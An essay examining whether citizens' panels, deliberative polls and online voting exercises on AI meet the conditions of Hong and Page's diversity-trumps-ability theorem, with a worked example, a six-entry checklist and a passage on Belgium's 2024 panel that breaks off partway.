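# Do public deliberations on AI meet the conditions under which diverse groups beat experts?

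## The claim that diverse groups can beat experts, and the AI deliberations it might support

A public deliberation is an organised exercise where members of the public learn about an issue, discuss it or vote on it, and produce a recorded result. Governments, universities and companies have held several on artificial intelligence (AI), covering questions from care in old age to the rules a chatbot should follow. Most participants have no training in the subject, but their conclusions go to ministers, parliaments and the firms that build AI systems, who must decide how far to trust them.

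One reason to trust public deliberations on AI is a mathematical theorem. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, proved that under certain conditions a randomly drawn group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individuals. This is the diversity-beats-ability theorem (the literature mostly calls it "diversity trumps ability"). Political philosophers have since used it to argue that ordinary citizens can judge public questions at least as well as experts.

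### The claim and its origin

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, gives an everyday example in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2012). In her account, muggers kept attacking people on a bridge in New Haven, Connecticut, and residents met the police and city officials to find a solution. The police parked a car nearby in the evenings, but the muggings resumed whenever it left. Somebody then suggested lighting the bridge. A technician objected that a high-voltage system under the bridge made electric lights difficult, so somebody else suggested solar lamps. The city accountant said there was no money for them, and another participant suggested federal stimulus funds. The city bought three solar lamps for $40,000, and by November 2010 Landemore knew of no further mugging there.

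Each speaker in this story fixed one flaw in the current proposal. The police, who knew most about crime, had considered only two approaches, catching the muggers or scaring them off. Landemore grants that she has partly reconstructed the anecdote and that only a lasting fall in crime would show that the lamps were the right solution. The technician and the accountant were also specialists, so the police were beaten by a mixed group rather than a group of laypeople.

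Hong and Page frame the general question as a hiring problem. A firm tests 1,000 reasonably capable applicants, who score from 60% to 90%, and must choose between hiring twenty of the top scorers and hiring twenty applicants at random. The better choice depends largely on the applicants' heuristics, which are the ways they try to improve on their current answer. Top scorers in a large pool tend to have similar heuristics, so they get stuck in the same places. Twenty random applicants are individually weaker, but when one gets stuck, another may find a better answer.

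The idea came by accident from a computer model of problem solvers that Page built for fun while he was an assistant professor at Caltech, as he recalls in *Making the Difference* (2007). He saw the random groups win and brought in Hong to help find out when this had to happen. In their published version, 2,000 points lie on a circle, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. A simulated agent tries three step lengths in a fixed order, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. The next agent starts from that point, and so on round the group until nobody can improve the answer. This procedure may be called a relay search.

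Over 50 trials, ten random agents averaged 94.5 and the ten best agents 92.6. With twenty agents in each group, the averages were closer, at 94.7 and 93.8, because the top twenty were less alike than the top ten. The agents also differed little in ability. In the single run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Diversity made up for a difference of at most three points, which leaves open how a random group would do if its members were far less able than the specialists.

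### What has to be true for it to hold

Page popularized the result in his book *The Difference* (2007), where he made clear that it holds only under certain conditions. Four of them matter for judging a deliberation.

- *Capability condition:* each member can recognise and make some improvements and does not make an answer worse.
- *Diversity condition:* wherever the group is stuck short of the best answer, at least one member can find an improvement.
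- *Pool-size condition:* the members come from a large and varied pool, and the group itself is large enough.
- *Aggregation condition:* the group combines contributions so that one member's improvement becomes the next member's starting point.

Behind these stands a further assumption, the shared standard, which is that all members would rank the candidate answers in the same order.

Page's own examples show that the conditions exclude some cases. Anthropologists and economists working in a physics laboratory will not produce cold fusion, however differently they think. From a pool of only fifteen people, the best ten should beat a random ten, because any ten of the fifteen will be diverse. Page also requires that the problem be hard enough that no single person always solves it, a condition that AI policy questions easily meet.

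The shared standard is a bigger problem in politics. Henry Farrell, who reviewed the book for Crooked Timber (2007), points to Page's distinction between people who want the same things but disagree about the means and people whose basic goals conflict. Disagreement about means helps the search for better answers, but when goals conflict, one member's improvement may make things worse for another. Farrell's main complaint is that Page says little about how people communicate, or fail to, and mostly assumes that their insights combine without difficulty. Hong and Page acknowledge that their model omits communication and learning. That is a considerable omission if the model is applied to public deliberations, which consist largely of both.

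### From problem solving to democracy

Landemore defends democracy by arguing that deliberation among citizens or their representatives is, in essential part, problem solving. In problem solving, she argues, a group's cognitive diversity (the variety of ways its members think) matters more than their average ability. Including more people normally brings in more ways of thinking, so a more inclusive group should reach better decisions, even if the newcomers lower its average ability somewhat. She calls this generalisation "numbers trump ability". Hong and Page compared groups of equal size, so the step from diversity to numbers is her own, and she bases it on the plausibility of a link between the two.

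A whole population cannot hold one conversation, so somebody has to choose who takes part. Elections favour the educated, the rich and people who like campaigning, who may well think alike. Landemore therefore prefers a lottery, which reproduces the population's diversity on a small scale. Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, adds the example of *Twelve Angry Men*, a film in which one juror's doubt about a guilty verdict starts a discussion that ends in a unanimous acquittal. Because the film is fiction, it illustrates how the mechanism would work without showing how often it does. Landemore acknowledges this limit in the paper with the New Haven example, where she describes the argument as purely a priori and says that applying it to real democracies would take more work on whether its assumptions hold there.

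Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2013) made the case at length and drew much criticism. Ancell (2017), in *Democracy isn't that smart*, argues that Hong and Page's results count against her conclusion, because they suggest that at least some non-democratic arrangements would decide better. In the original paper, Hong and Page remark that an ideal group would be both able and diverse, which lends this reading some support. A council of experts from many disciplines fits that description better than a council of experts who all trained together, and showing that a group can beat the second is little evidence that it can beat the first. Benson, in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, objects to the reliance on an "oracle", something that lets the group recognise a better answer once somebody has proposed it. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015)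 argues that informal versions of the theorem written for democratic theorists are inaccurate and have misled some of the critics as well.

Landemore's case for the lottery also fits a parliament better than a panel on AI. She rejects deliberately picking people for their unusual perspectives, mainly because nobody can predict which problems a parliament will face over several years, or therefore whose perspectives it will need. She concedes that if the problems were known in advance, it would generally be better to give deviant perspectives extra seats. The organisers of a deliberation on AI do know the topic in advance. By her reasoning, they might do better to add people with relevant and uncommon experience, such as a nurse who works with diagnostic software or a moderator of online content, than to rely on the lottery alone. She warns, however, that the categories available for such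 a selection are usually crude.

### Three formats

The exercises on AI come in three formats, which differ in what participants do with one another's contributions.

A citizens' panel brings together a few dozen people chosen by stratified lottery (a random draw with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education). They meet over several days, hear experts and write joint recommendations. The EPFL AI Center, part of the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised a typical panel in French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. It met for four full days. The final report, *Assemblée citoyenne sur l'intelligence artificielle* (EPFL AI Center, 2026), sets out 20 proposals by 40 citizens alongside a survey of 734 people.

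A deliberative poll is a survey taken before and after a sample of the public reads briefings, talks in small groups and questions experts. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the format. The result is the change in participants' individual answers, and they do not have to agree or draft a text. Better-designed polls also put the same questions to a control group of comparable people who do not take part. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has used the format in its Community Forums.

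In online statement voting, participants may never talk to one another. On Polis, the best-known tool, they submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software then groups people who vote alike. The AI company Anthropic used Polis in Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in which members of the public proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot.

| Exercise | Format | Year | Place | Participants | Question |
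|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI | Citizens' panel | 2024 | Belgium | 60 | How should the European Union deal with AI? |
| Swiss citizens' assembly on AI | Citizens' panel | 2025 | French-speaking Switzerland | 40 | How do citizens see AI, and what do they propose? |
| Meta's Community Forum on generative AI | Deliberative poll | 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | about 1,500 | What principles should guide AI chatbots? |
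| Collective Constitutional AI | Online statement voting | 2023 | United States | about 1,000 | What rules should an AI chatbot follow? |

Whether the theorem applies to a deliberation depends on the format. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) notes that discussions of diversity in decision-making usually concern search problems, deliberation or voting. Hong and Page's result is about search. A panel that drafts and redrafts a common text resembles a relay search, at least in outline. Participants in a deliberative poll may learn from one another, but they don't pass along a common answer, and voting on a Polis statement doesn't change it. Trusting the conclusions of a poll or a vote may therefore require a different argument.

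### What a conclusion can be evidence of

Epistemic weight is how far a conclusion should move a reasonable person's belief about its subject. It cannot be judged for a deliberation as a whole, because a single recommendation often contains different kinds of claims. From April to June 2026, for example, the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia held a citizens' assembly on AI and digital services for older people. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026), the assembly's members proposed a chatbot as the central digital point of contact for questions about long-term care.

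Whether this is good advice depends partly on facts and forecasts, such as whether frail people and their relatives will use such a chatbot and how often it will give them wrong information. We can later score those forecasts as right or wrong. It also depends on whether the policy would work, meaning that it would get people to the right help faster than offices and telephone lines do. Judging that takes forecasts, an agreed goal and a comparison with the alternatives. The proposal is also evidence of what people want once they have learned something about the subject. Participants have an authority on their own preferences that they lack on error rates, but we still need to check whether they resemble the population they speak for, and whether the briefings informed or steered them.

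Of these, the theorem best suits the search for a workable policy, provided that the members share a goal. Where people want different things, there may be no single best answer. One member of a panel may accept less privacy for better medical research while another refuses, and neither has made a mistake that the other could correct. *Citizens' jury wants more participation in AI research* (2025) reports that a jury in Baden-Württemberg made nine proposals, including a secure infrastructure for data donations. That proposal is partly a technical design and partly a judgement about what people ought to share.

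Democratic legitimacy is separate from epistemic weight. It depends on whether the people a decision binds have good reason to accept it as properly made, for instance because everybody had an equal chance of taking part. A fairly chosen panel can still be wrong about what a technology will do. Landemore presents her argument as a supplement to the older ones from fairness, equality and consent. The supplement is attractive because of a worry described by the philosopher David Estlund, that if some people know better, it may seem to follow that they should rule. Landemore replies that on most political questions the group as a whole knows best. If the theorem doesn't apply, that reply loses much of its support, but the arguments from fairness and consent are unaffected. The organisers of the Swiss panel gave a similar argument for convening it. They said citizens should be able to help shape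 the technology and not merely undergo its effects, which is a reason to hold a panel even if its members know no more about AI than anyone else.

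## What the claim requires, and how each requirement can be checked

Page's four conditions are plain-language versions of the assumptions in the 2004 paper. In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) counts eleven assumptions behind the result and criticizes the popular versions for omitting several of them. Checking a real deliberation therefore has to start from the original model.

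### The 2004 model

Hong and Page begin with a finite set of possible answers to one problem. A value function V gives each answer x a number, V(x), and exactly one answer has the highest value. A problem solver is a rule φ (phi) that takes the current answer and returns either a different answer or the same one. If φ(x) = x, the solver is stuck at x. All solvers use the same V, which formalizes the shared standard.

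The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, restates the assumptions about solvers as follows.

- Nobody makes an answer worse: V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x.
- A second try adds nothing: φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- The problem is difficult: for every solver there is a starting answer from which that solver fails to reach the best one.
- The solvers are diverse: for every answer x except the best, at least one solver has φ(x) ≠ x.
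- One solver is the best: a single solver has the highest average V(φ(x)) over all starting answers.

A group works by relay search, and its score is the average value of its final answers over all possible starts.

### Five drafts and three people

Suppose a hospital needs a rule on telling patients when software helped read their scans. There are five possible drafts, with values from 20 to 100. Drafts 1 and 2 are vague. Draft 3 is clear but leaves out the patient's right to a second reading. Draft 4 is complete, but patients cannot follow it. Draft 5 is complete and clear.

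Ruth and Karl, both lawyers, each turn a vague draft into draft 4, but neither sees what is wrong with draft 4. Ruth also notices that draft 3 is missing a right, but Karl does not. Mina, a former patient, cannot improve the first three drafts, but she can rewrite draft 4 in plain language.

| Draft on the table | Value | Ruth's result | Karl's result | Mina's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
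| 2 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 60 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 80 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average value reached | | 88 | 80 | 64 |

If the hospital appoints the two best people, Ruth and Karl, they average 88, which is no better than Ruth alone. They get stuck on draft 4 from three of the five starts. Karl and Mina are the two weakest individually, but together they average 92. They reach draft 5 from every start except draft 3, where both are stuck. From draft 1, for example, Karl writes draft 4 and Mina turns it into draft 5. Ruth and Mina reach draft 5 from every start.

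Mina helps because the one draft she can improve, draft 4, is where the lawyers are stuck. If she could improve only draft 3, she would be just as different from them, but pairing her with Ruth would change nothing. Nobody could then improve draft 4, so the diversity assumption would fail.

### What the theorem compares

The theorem concerns groups larger than these pairs. Hong and Page assume an unlimited supply of every kind of solver, so a Ruth can be drawn more than once. Each kind has some chance of coming up at every draw. They compare N₁ solvers drawn at random with the N₁ individually best out of N solvers drawn at random. They prove that, with probability one, there are values of N and N₁, with N₁ no larger than N, for which the first group jointly scores higher than the second.

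Thompson explains the proof with throws of a die, and it works the same way with the three people. If we draw twenty solvers at random, the chance that Ruth, Karl or Mina is missing is about one in a thousand, so the group almost certainly reaches draft 5 from every start. If we instead draw a thousand and keep the best twenty, all twenty are Ruths, because Ruth scores highest and about a third of the thousand are Ruths. A second try adds nothing, so twenty Ruths average 88, the same as one. The random group wins by 100 to 88, and larger draws bring the probability of this result as close to certainty as we like.

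The result is much less surprising when seen this way. Thompson summarizes it as saying that everybody in the pool, working together, does better than the best member working alone. She also points out that N and N₁ generally have to be much larger than the number of distinct solvers, so an employer could apply the theorem only by cloning the applicants. Romaniega adds that the theorem doesn't answer the hiring question Hong and Page used to introduce it. The theorem compares the top scorer with a group large enough to include whoever is needed to beat that person.

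Romaniega sometimes overstates his case. In an example with four answers and three solvers, he says that a random group must include the best solver to beat that solver. But in his own table, the other two solvers together average 13/16, while the best one averages 3/4. Karl and Mina also beat Ruth without her help.

The assumption about copies is harder to defend. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one algorithm, told to paint a house, will paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people are unlikely to. If similar experts can divide the work, or make more progress with more time, a group of them may do better than one alone, and the proof no longer holds.

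The theorem was also false as printed. Thompson's counterexample has two answers of equal value. One solver turns the first into the second and another turns it back, so the group can keep changing its answer forever without improving it. Assuming that no two answers have equal value fixes this. Romaniega found another mistake. Hong and Page wrote that without such ties there would be a single best solver, but he constructed a case without ties in which two quite different solvers share first place. Together, these two solvers find the best answer from every starting point, so no random group can beat them. The same may be true of a real council of leading experts from different disciplines.

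*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports two replies to the critics. Page argued in 2015 that the problem of ties is easy to avoid, and Kuehn argued in 2017 that Thompson's other points do little damage to the way political theorists use the result. Kuehn's reply is plausible as far as the mechanism goes. A theorem can be true even if it follows almost immediately from its assumptions, and people who never make an answer worse and never all get stuck will reach the best one. But applying the theorem then depends almost entirely on showing that a given group meets those conditions. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a random group of ordinary size beats an equally large group of top performers, so the evidence for that has to come from simulations.

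### What the simulations add

Grim and colleagues regard the simulation, in which agents move around a circle of 2,000 random values, as the main support for the claim. They repeated it on 1,000 circles with groups of nine agents. The random groups averaged 94.82 and the groups of top scorers averaged 92.53. The random group scored higher in 97.6% of the runs.

The agents in the simulation do not satisfy the theorem's diversity assumption. Thompson shows why with agents who can look at most 20 points ahead. If the highest point on the circle is not among the 20 points after the second-highest, every agent who lands on the second-highest is stuck there. With 2,000 random values, the highest point is out of reach in this way about 99 times in 100. Thompson concludes that the theorem and the simulation are unrelated. Grim and colleagues conclude from the same mismatch that random groups usually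 win even under weaker conditions than the theorem's. Their conclusion is more useful, since no real panel will meet the strict conditions.

A more serious difficulty is that the top scorers in this simulation were mostly lucky, so a random group that beats them has hardly beaten experts. Each circle has its own random values, so a set of steps that does well on one circle has no advantage on the next. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, cut the circles in half and found that an agent's score on one half explained only 1% of the variation in scores on the other. They compare the agents to wine judges. Robert Hodgson had judges at the California State Fair taste the same wine several times without knowing it. About one judge in ten rated it consistently, and those judges were no more consistent than the rest the following year.

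To get something closer to expertise, the same researchers (the two papers share five authors) made the problem smoother. They set random values only at some points and joined them with straight slopes, so that neighbouring answers had similar values. Agents who did well on one circle now tended to do well on others. When the random points were on average more than about four steps apart, the groups of top scorers won narrowly. At six steps they averaged 0.760 against 0.756 for the random groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. At one to three steps, the random groups still won, even though agents who did well on one circle already tended to do well on others. Random groups can therefore beat real experts in this model, but only within a narrow range of spacings.

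Policy questions probably differ in the same way. Limiting how long a company may keep chatbot conversations looks like a smooth problem, because a slightly longer limit has only slightly different effects, and someone who has worked on data storage elsewhere will have a good idea which limits to consider. A package of rules on liability, purchasing and staff training that works only if all its parts fit together looks more rugged, though nobody has measured how smooth either problem is.

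Whether random groups beat the top scorers also depends on how many heuristics are available. With a smoothing factor of 8 (random points about eight steps apart), the top scorers won when agents could choose from 12 step lengths, and the random groups won when they could choose from 24. Grim and colleagues found that, as a rough rule, the number of available step lengths had to be about three times the smoothing factor for random groups to win. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* similarly finds that random groups tend to search in more varied ways than experts when the problem is rugged and many heuristics are available.

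Holman and colleagues also tested groups that mixed experts with random members. In relay search, including one expert in an otherwise random group never made it worse, at any level of smoothness. On the smoother problems, the best groups consisted mostly of experts, with one or two random members. Citizens' panels normally hear specialists. If the specialists may comment on drafts as well as give opening talks, the panel is closer to a mixed group than to a random one, and the specialists are partly responsible for its results.

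*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, is more critical. It concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence about whether or when it does. The reversals in the other simulations support that conclusion. The simulations are a good guide to which features of a group and a problem matter, but we can't use them to predict whether sixty citizens will do better than ten engineers.

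### A shared standard and more than two answers

The first requirement to check is that all solvers judge answers by the same standard, because otherwise "improvement" has no fixed meaning. Formally, if solver i has a value function Vᵢ, then Vᵢ(x) = V(x) for every solver i and every answer x.

Suppose Mina cares about brevity more than completeness and ranks draft 2 above draft 4. Whenever Ruth turns draft 2 into draft 4, Mina turns it back, so more time will not help them. If the hospital requires unanimity instead, the discussion stops at whichever draft they had when they began to disagree.

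In the model, the value of each answer is given. Nobody can look up that value for a political question, and Romaniega asks how anyone could then verify assumptions about it. Organisers can, however, observe whether participants talk as if they shared an aim. They can ask participants what a good outcome would achieve before showing them any proposals, and they can record why people oppose the final text. An objection such as "This will not reach the patients who need it" is about means, and evidence could settle it, whereas "The state should not be doing this at all" is about ends.

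Final votes also help check the assumptions. If the assumptions hold, relay search ends only when nobody wants to change the answer, and a large enough random group always agrees on the best one. A substantial minority against a recommendation therefore shows that some assumption has failed or that the search ended early. Unanimity is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, since people also agree out of politeness or fatigue. Romaniega treats the predicted unanimity as a reason to doubt the assumptions.

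Each recommendation gets its own grade, because the same panel may be divided over whether an employer should monitor staff with AI and still agree entirely on how an employer who does so should inform them.

The theorem also requires more than two options, as John Weymark of Vanderbilt University proved in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*. With only two, its assumptions contradict each other. It assumes that nobody makes an answer worse, so anybody who starts from the better option stays there. The diversity assumption requires that somebody leave the worse option, and the only other option is the better one. That person therefore finds the best answer from either start, which contradicts the assumption that every solver sometimes fails.

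With three options the contradiction disappears. One solver may be able to move from the worst option to the middle one but get stuck there, while another can only move from the middle option to the best. Like Karl and Mina, they can get from the worst option to the best only by working together.

Weymark notes in the working-paper version that deliberative assemblies often restrict themselves to two options. If a panel writes its own proposals and then votes yes or no on each, the theorem may apply to the drafting, where many texts are possible, but not to the vote. It also doesn't apply to participants' judgement of a finished statement when they can only agree or disagree with it.

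Recent work on such decisions uses other models. Karge starts from the Condorcet jury theorem, on when majorities tend to be right, and counts a group as more diverse if its members are less likely to copy an opinion leader. Let Δp be the margin by which the average member is likelier to approve the right option than a wrong one, and π the chance that a member follows the leader. One group then gets a competence advantage of λ, and the other gets a chance of following the leader that is lower by ε. The more diverse group comes out ahead when

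ε ≥ λ(1 − π) / (1 + Δp).

In Karge's example, Δp is 0.5, π is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, which gives a threshold of about 0.053. If members of the able group follow the leader 20% of the time, the diverse group meets the threshold if its members do so 14% of the time. That difference is small, but the formula compares guaranteed minimum chances of success, and the group with the higher minimum may not have the higher actual chance. Diversity here also means independence from one influence, while Hong and Page meant different ways of searching. Karge's result supports letting people vote without pressure, but it does not show that relay search works for binary questions.

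Duijf (2026) also considers yes-or-no questions in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*. In an earlier simulation study, *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, agents used a set of cues to judge which of two options was larger. Diversity mattered more under some conditions and ability under others. So there may be good arguments for trusting diverse groups on binary questions, but they have to rest on their own assumptions.

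### Capability

Formally, the capability condition is V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every answer and every member. This is much stricter than requiring members to be reasonably well informed. A member may fail to find an improvement, but must never mistake a worse answer for a better one and must recognise the best answer on seeing it.

One lapse is enough to spoil the search. Suppose Mina, trying to shorten draft 5, strikes out the right to a second reading because she thinks another paragraph covers it, which turns draft 5 into draft 3. Ruth will put the clause back, Mina will strike it out again, and the result will depend on who speaks last. In a real meeting, Ruth would explain why the clause matters, so a real group may do better here than the model.

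Romaniega uses the same weakness to prove a theorem with the opposite conclusion. He lets members contradict one another, which can deadlock a group, and compares two groups. Members of the able group never make an answer worse and resemble one another in many situations. The diverse group has someone with a different idea almost everywhere, but with a minimal loss of ability. Under his assumptions, the able group does better. He claims only that the choice of assumptions decides which group wins, not that the theorem shows anything about society. Still, his result is a reason to worry about small errors as well as plain incompetence.

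The capability condition is the same as the "oracle" that Benson objects to. Benson's alternative model does not require it. In that model, each additional member who thinks in the same way adds less to the group, so a new type of thinker tends to add more than another of a familiar type. This may be a better starting point for complex questions, where people cannot simply see which answer is better. It gives a reason to include different types of thinkers, but it does not guarantee that the group will find the best answer.

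How much ability matters also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier research and reports that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, while ability matters more on hard technical or mathematical problems. Some AI questions are technical, such as how to test a medical system for errors.

The most common evidence of participants' capability is their answers to knowledge questions, ideally asked before and after the deliberation and also put to a control group. The scores need to be compared with what guessing would produce. Someone who guesses gets about half of true-or-false questions right, so an average of 55% shows very little knowledge, even if it rose from 50%. The questions also have to cover the subject of the recommendations, because participants who can explain how a language model learns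 from text may still know nothing about how hospitals buy software.

Knowledge scores are only indirect evidence, though, because someone can know facts about AI without seeing that one rule is better than another. Specialists who did not take part can provide better evidence by checking the recommendations for factual errors and unworkable provisions. Earlier drafts can also show whether the group dropped an impossible proposal, which means somebody recognised the mistake, or lost a sound provision, which made its answer worse.

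### Diversity

Hong and Page wrote the diversity condition as φ(x) ≠ x for at least one member, meaning that at least one member would change the answer x. If nobody makes answers worse and no two answers tie, any such change is an improvement. A group whose members differ in many ways can still fail the condition if they all get stuck on the same answer because they overlook the same thing.

One dispute about the simulation is over how to measure diversity. Hong and Page measured it by comparing the agents' lists of three step lengths position by position and counting the differences. Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity by this measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She argued that if diversity caused the random groups' success, more of it should have helped. She attributed their success instead to randomness, which is well known to improve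 many algorithms. She also observed that one could equally well call the measure "hostility" and conclude that hostile teams work best.

Grim and colleagues reply that the measure of diversity was flawed. It counts an agent with steps 1, 2, 3 and another with steps 3, 1, 2 as completely different because no position in the lists matches, although both try exactly the same steps. They think coverage matters instead, meaning how many of the available step lengths at least one group member has. Groups they built for maximum coverage, with almost no randomness, clearly outperformed the random groups. Daniel Singer, one of the colleagues, also published his own rejoinder in 2019.

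On this point, Thompson's own data support the reply by Singer and his colleagues. She lists the ten best agents from one run and a sample of ten random ones. The two groups are close on the place-by-place measure, with totals of 120 and 131 out of a possible 135. But the ten best agents use only 10 of the 20 step lengths, while the ten random agents use 19. Choosing agents at random is a convenient way to get variety when nobody knows which variety will be useful, but a group chosen for variety can do better still.

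Checking a real exercise therefore means finding out how many different approaches its members bring, and demographic figures are only a rough guide to that. When the paper came out, the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* stressed that the study was about how people encode and attack problems, not necessarily about race, gender, age or life experience. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people draw unjustified conclusions when they move between concepts of diversity. A stratified lottery produces a group that resembles the population, so if most of the population would overlook the same flaw in a draft, most of the group would too.

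Demographic variety is still some evidence. People who have been refused a loan by a computer, or who use a screen reader, are likely to notice things that others miss, and such experiences vary with age and income. For better evidence, the organisers could ask participants, before they talk to one another, to write down what is wrong with a first proposal and how they would change it, and then count the distinct answers. Minutes that record who raised which problem serve the same purpose. If everyone has read one briefing and heard the same four speakers, the organisers could also check whether the participants' objections go beyond those in the briefing, because shared material can leave everybody stuck on the same proposal.

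### Pool size

In the theorem, the random group has to be large enough to contain every kind of solver it needs. The required size depends on how many kinds there are and how rare they are, and Hong and Page set no limit on it. Thompson identifies this as the coupon collector's problem from probability theory, which asks how many packets you must buy to get a complete set of cards. With six equally common kinds, it takes about 15 random draws on average to get them all. With a hundred equally common kinds, it takes about 519, and a group of sixty would contain only about 45 of the kinds.

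The same arithmetic applies to a citizens' panel. If one person in a hundred has the experience needed to spot the flaw in a proposal, a randomly drawn panel of sixty has a 45% chance of including such a person, while a discussion table of ten has a chance of just under 10%. The relevant size is therefore that of the group in which people work on one another's answers. For this purpose, a deliberative poll with a thousand participants may be a hundred groups of ten.

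In the simulations, diversity was more of an advantage in larger groups. Holman and colleagues compared groups of three, six and nine. With three members, the top scorers won under the great majority of settings. Hong and Page's random groups were still ahead with forty members, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*.

Increasing a group's size has drawbacks for real groups that it does not have for simulated ones. Large groups may do worse on complex problems where it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is right. *The more the merrier?* found this for groups whose members work separately. It also cites earlier research on free riding, groupthink and the growing effort that coordination takes. It is seldom easy to demonstrate that a policy recommendation on AI is right, so adding people to a panel will not necessarily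 improve its recommendations.

Readers can check how much of the pool a group has drawn on by looking at how many people the organisers invited, how many accepted, how many dropped out and how many worked together at each stage. If the organisers invite 10,000 households by lottery and 200 people accept, they can choose only from those 200, who may all like the subject, trust institutions or have free weekends. Quotas correct only for the characteristics they cover, such as age and education.

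### Aggregation

The aggregation condition is that the group uses relay search, in which each person starts from the previous person's result. If Karl works first and Mina second, the result is φ_Mina(φ_Karl(x)). The hospital example below shows how much depends on this condition by keeping the three people's knowledge the same and changing only how it is combined.

| How the three combine their answers | Average value |
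|---|---|
| They take turns on one draft until nobody can improve it | 100 |
| They work separately, and somebody picks the best result | 92 |
| Ruth decides alone | 88 |
| They work separately, and the majority result wins | 80 |

The majority does worse than Ruth because voting discards what only one person knows. When the group starts from draft 4, only Mina writes draft 5, and the two lawyers outvote her. When it starts from draft 3, only Ruth writes draft 5, and the others outvote her. So a group can fully meet the capability and diversity conditions and still do worse than its best member.

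A tournament also works in place of taking turns. Hong and Page tested one in which all members search from the current answer and announce the best answer they find, the group adopts the best of these, and everyone starts again from there. They saw no difference between the two procedures on random circles. On smoother circles, Holman and colleagues found that the tournament widened the range of settings in which random groups won. In both procedures, members build on an improvement once somebody has found it.

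*Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared chains of people who each continued from the previous person's solution with groups whose members worked alone before the best solution was selected. In simulations and experiments, the better method depended on an aspect of the individuals' skill and on the complexity of the problem. An organiser may therefore have good reason to avoid joint drafting, but then cannot use relay search to argue that a diverse group will beat experts.

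Successive drafts show whether a later version keeps the gains of an earlier one and whether the changes came from different people. The rules of procedure show whether every participant can amend every text or only their own small group's. Many panels divide the work, so that one group writes on education and another on health, before everybody votes. Most participants therefore only approve or reject a given text, and only the few who wrote it build on one another's improvements. It also helps to know who wrote the drafts, because if a moderator or a hired writer merges the groups' notes, the participants need a chance to correct the result. The timetable ends most discussions before the participants have run out of improvements, though the minutes may not show this.

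### The checklist

The checklist has six entries: the shared standard, the number of possible answers and the four conditions. The first two come first because a recommendation that fails either gets no support from the theorem, whatever its other grades. Each entry gets one of four grades. "Not measured" means that the organisers collected or published nothing to judge by, and it should not count as a mild form of "met". The other three grades involve some discretion, since the formal conditions are all or nothing and no real group meets them in full. The figure of ten people, for instance, is a rule of thumb from the simulations.

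| Requirement | Evidence to look at | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Stated aims, reasons for dissent, final votes | Participants agree on the aim and argue about means | They agree on a broad aim but weigh its parts differently | They want incompatible outcomes |
| More than two answers | Form of the question | Participants can propose and change answers | They draft freely, but a yes-or-no vote decides what survives | They choose between two fixed answers |
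| Capability condition | Knowledge questions, specialists' reading of the result | Scores are well above guessing, and specialists find no serious error | Scores are well above guessing, but nobody has checked the result, or it contains some errors | Scores are close to guessing, or the result contains serious errors |
| Diversity condition | Separate proposals, relevant experience, record of who found which flaw | The record shows different people finding different flaws | Backgrounds vary, but there is no record of approaches | Participants share one background or one approach |
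| Pool-size condition | Invitations, acceptances, dropouts, size of working groups | A lottery draws on a broad population, and at least ten people work on each text | The lottery leaves much room for self-selection, or the working groups are smaller | A handful of people take part, or volunteers from a narrow circle |
| Aggregation condition | Successive drafts, rules on amendments | All participants can amend the text in turn, and the drafts show that they did | Small groups write, and the others only comment or vote | Nobody builds on anybody else's answer |

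## Citizens' panels on AI chosen by lot in Belgium and Switzerland

Of the three formats, the citizens' panel should be the most likely to pass the checklist, because its members write a text together and can correct one another's drafts. The organisers of two panels on AI, one in Belgium and one in French-speaking Switzerland, published enough about their procedures for outsiders to judge how far members did this.

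### The Belgian panel

In the first half of 2024 Belgium chaired the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet. Its foreign ministry used the occasion to ask a panel of 60 Belgians what Europe should do about AI. The panel first met less than three months after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the EU's law on the subject. The ministry hired Missions Publiques and Glassroots, two firms that specialise in citizen participation, and a communications agency. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) published the panel members' text, together with the organisers' account of the procedure, as *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*.

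The organisers sent letters to 16,200 addresses picked at random from a commercial database of three million residents. About 7% of the recipients, 1,170 people, signed up. The organisers drew 60 members from this group, with quotas for language, region, age, sex, socio-economic situation, origin and the right to vote in European elections in Belgium. People in difficult circumstances rarely volunteer for panels, so half of the letters went to them. Members received 320 euros, parents of young children had free childcare, and anyone who lived more than 100 kilometres away could stay in a hotel. All 60 came to the first weekend, and only three dropped out later.

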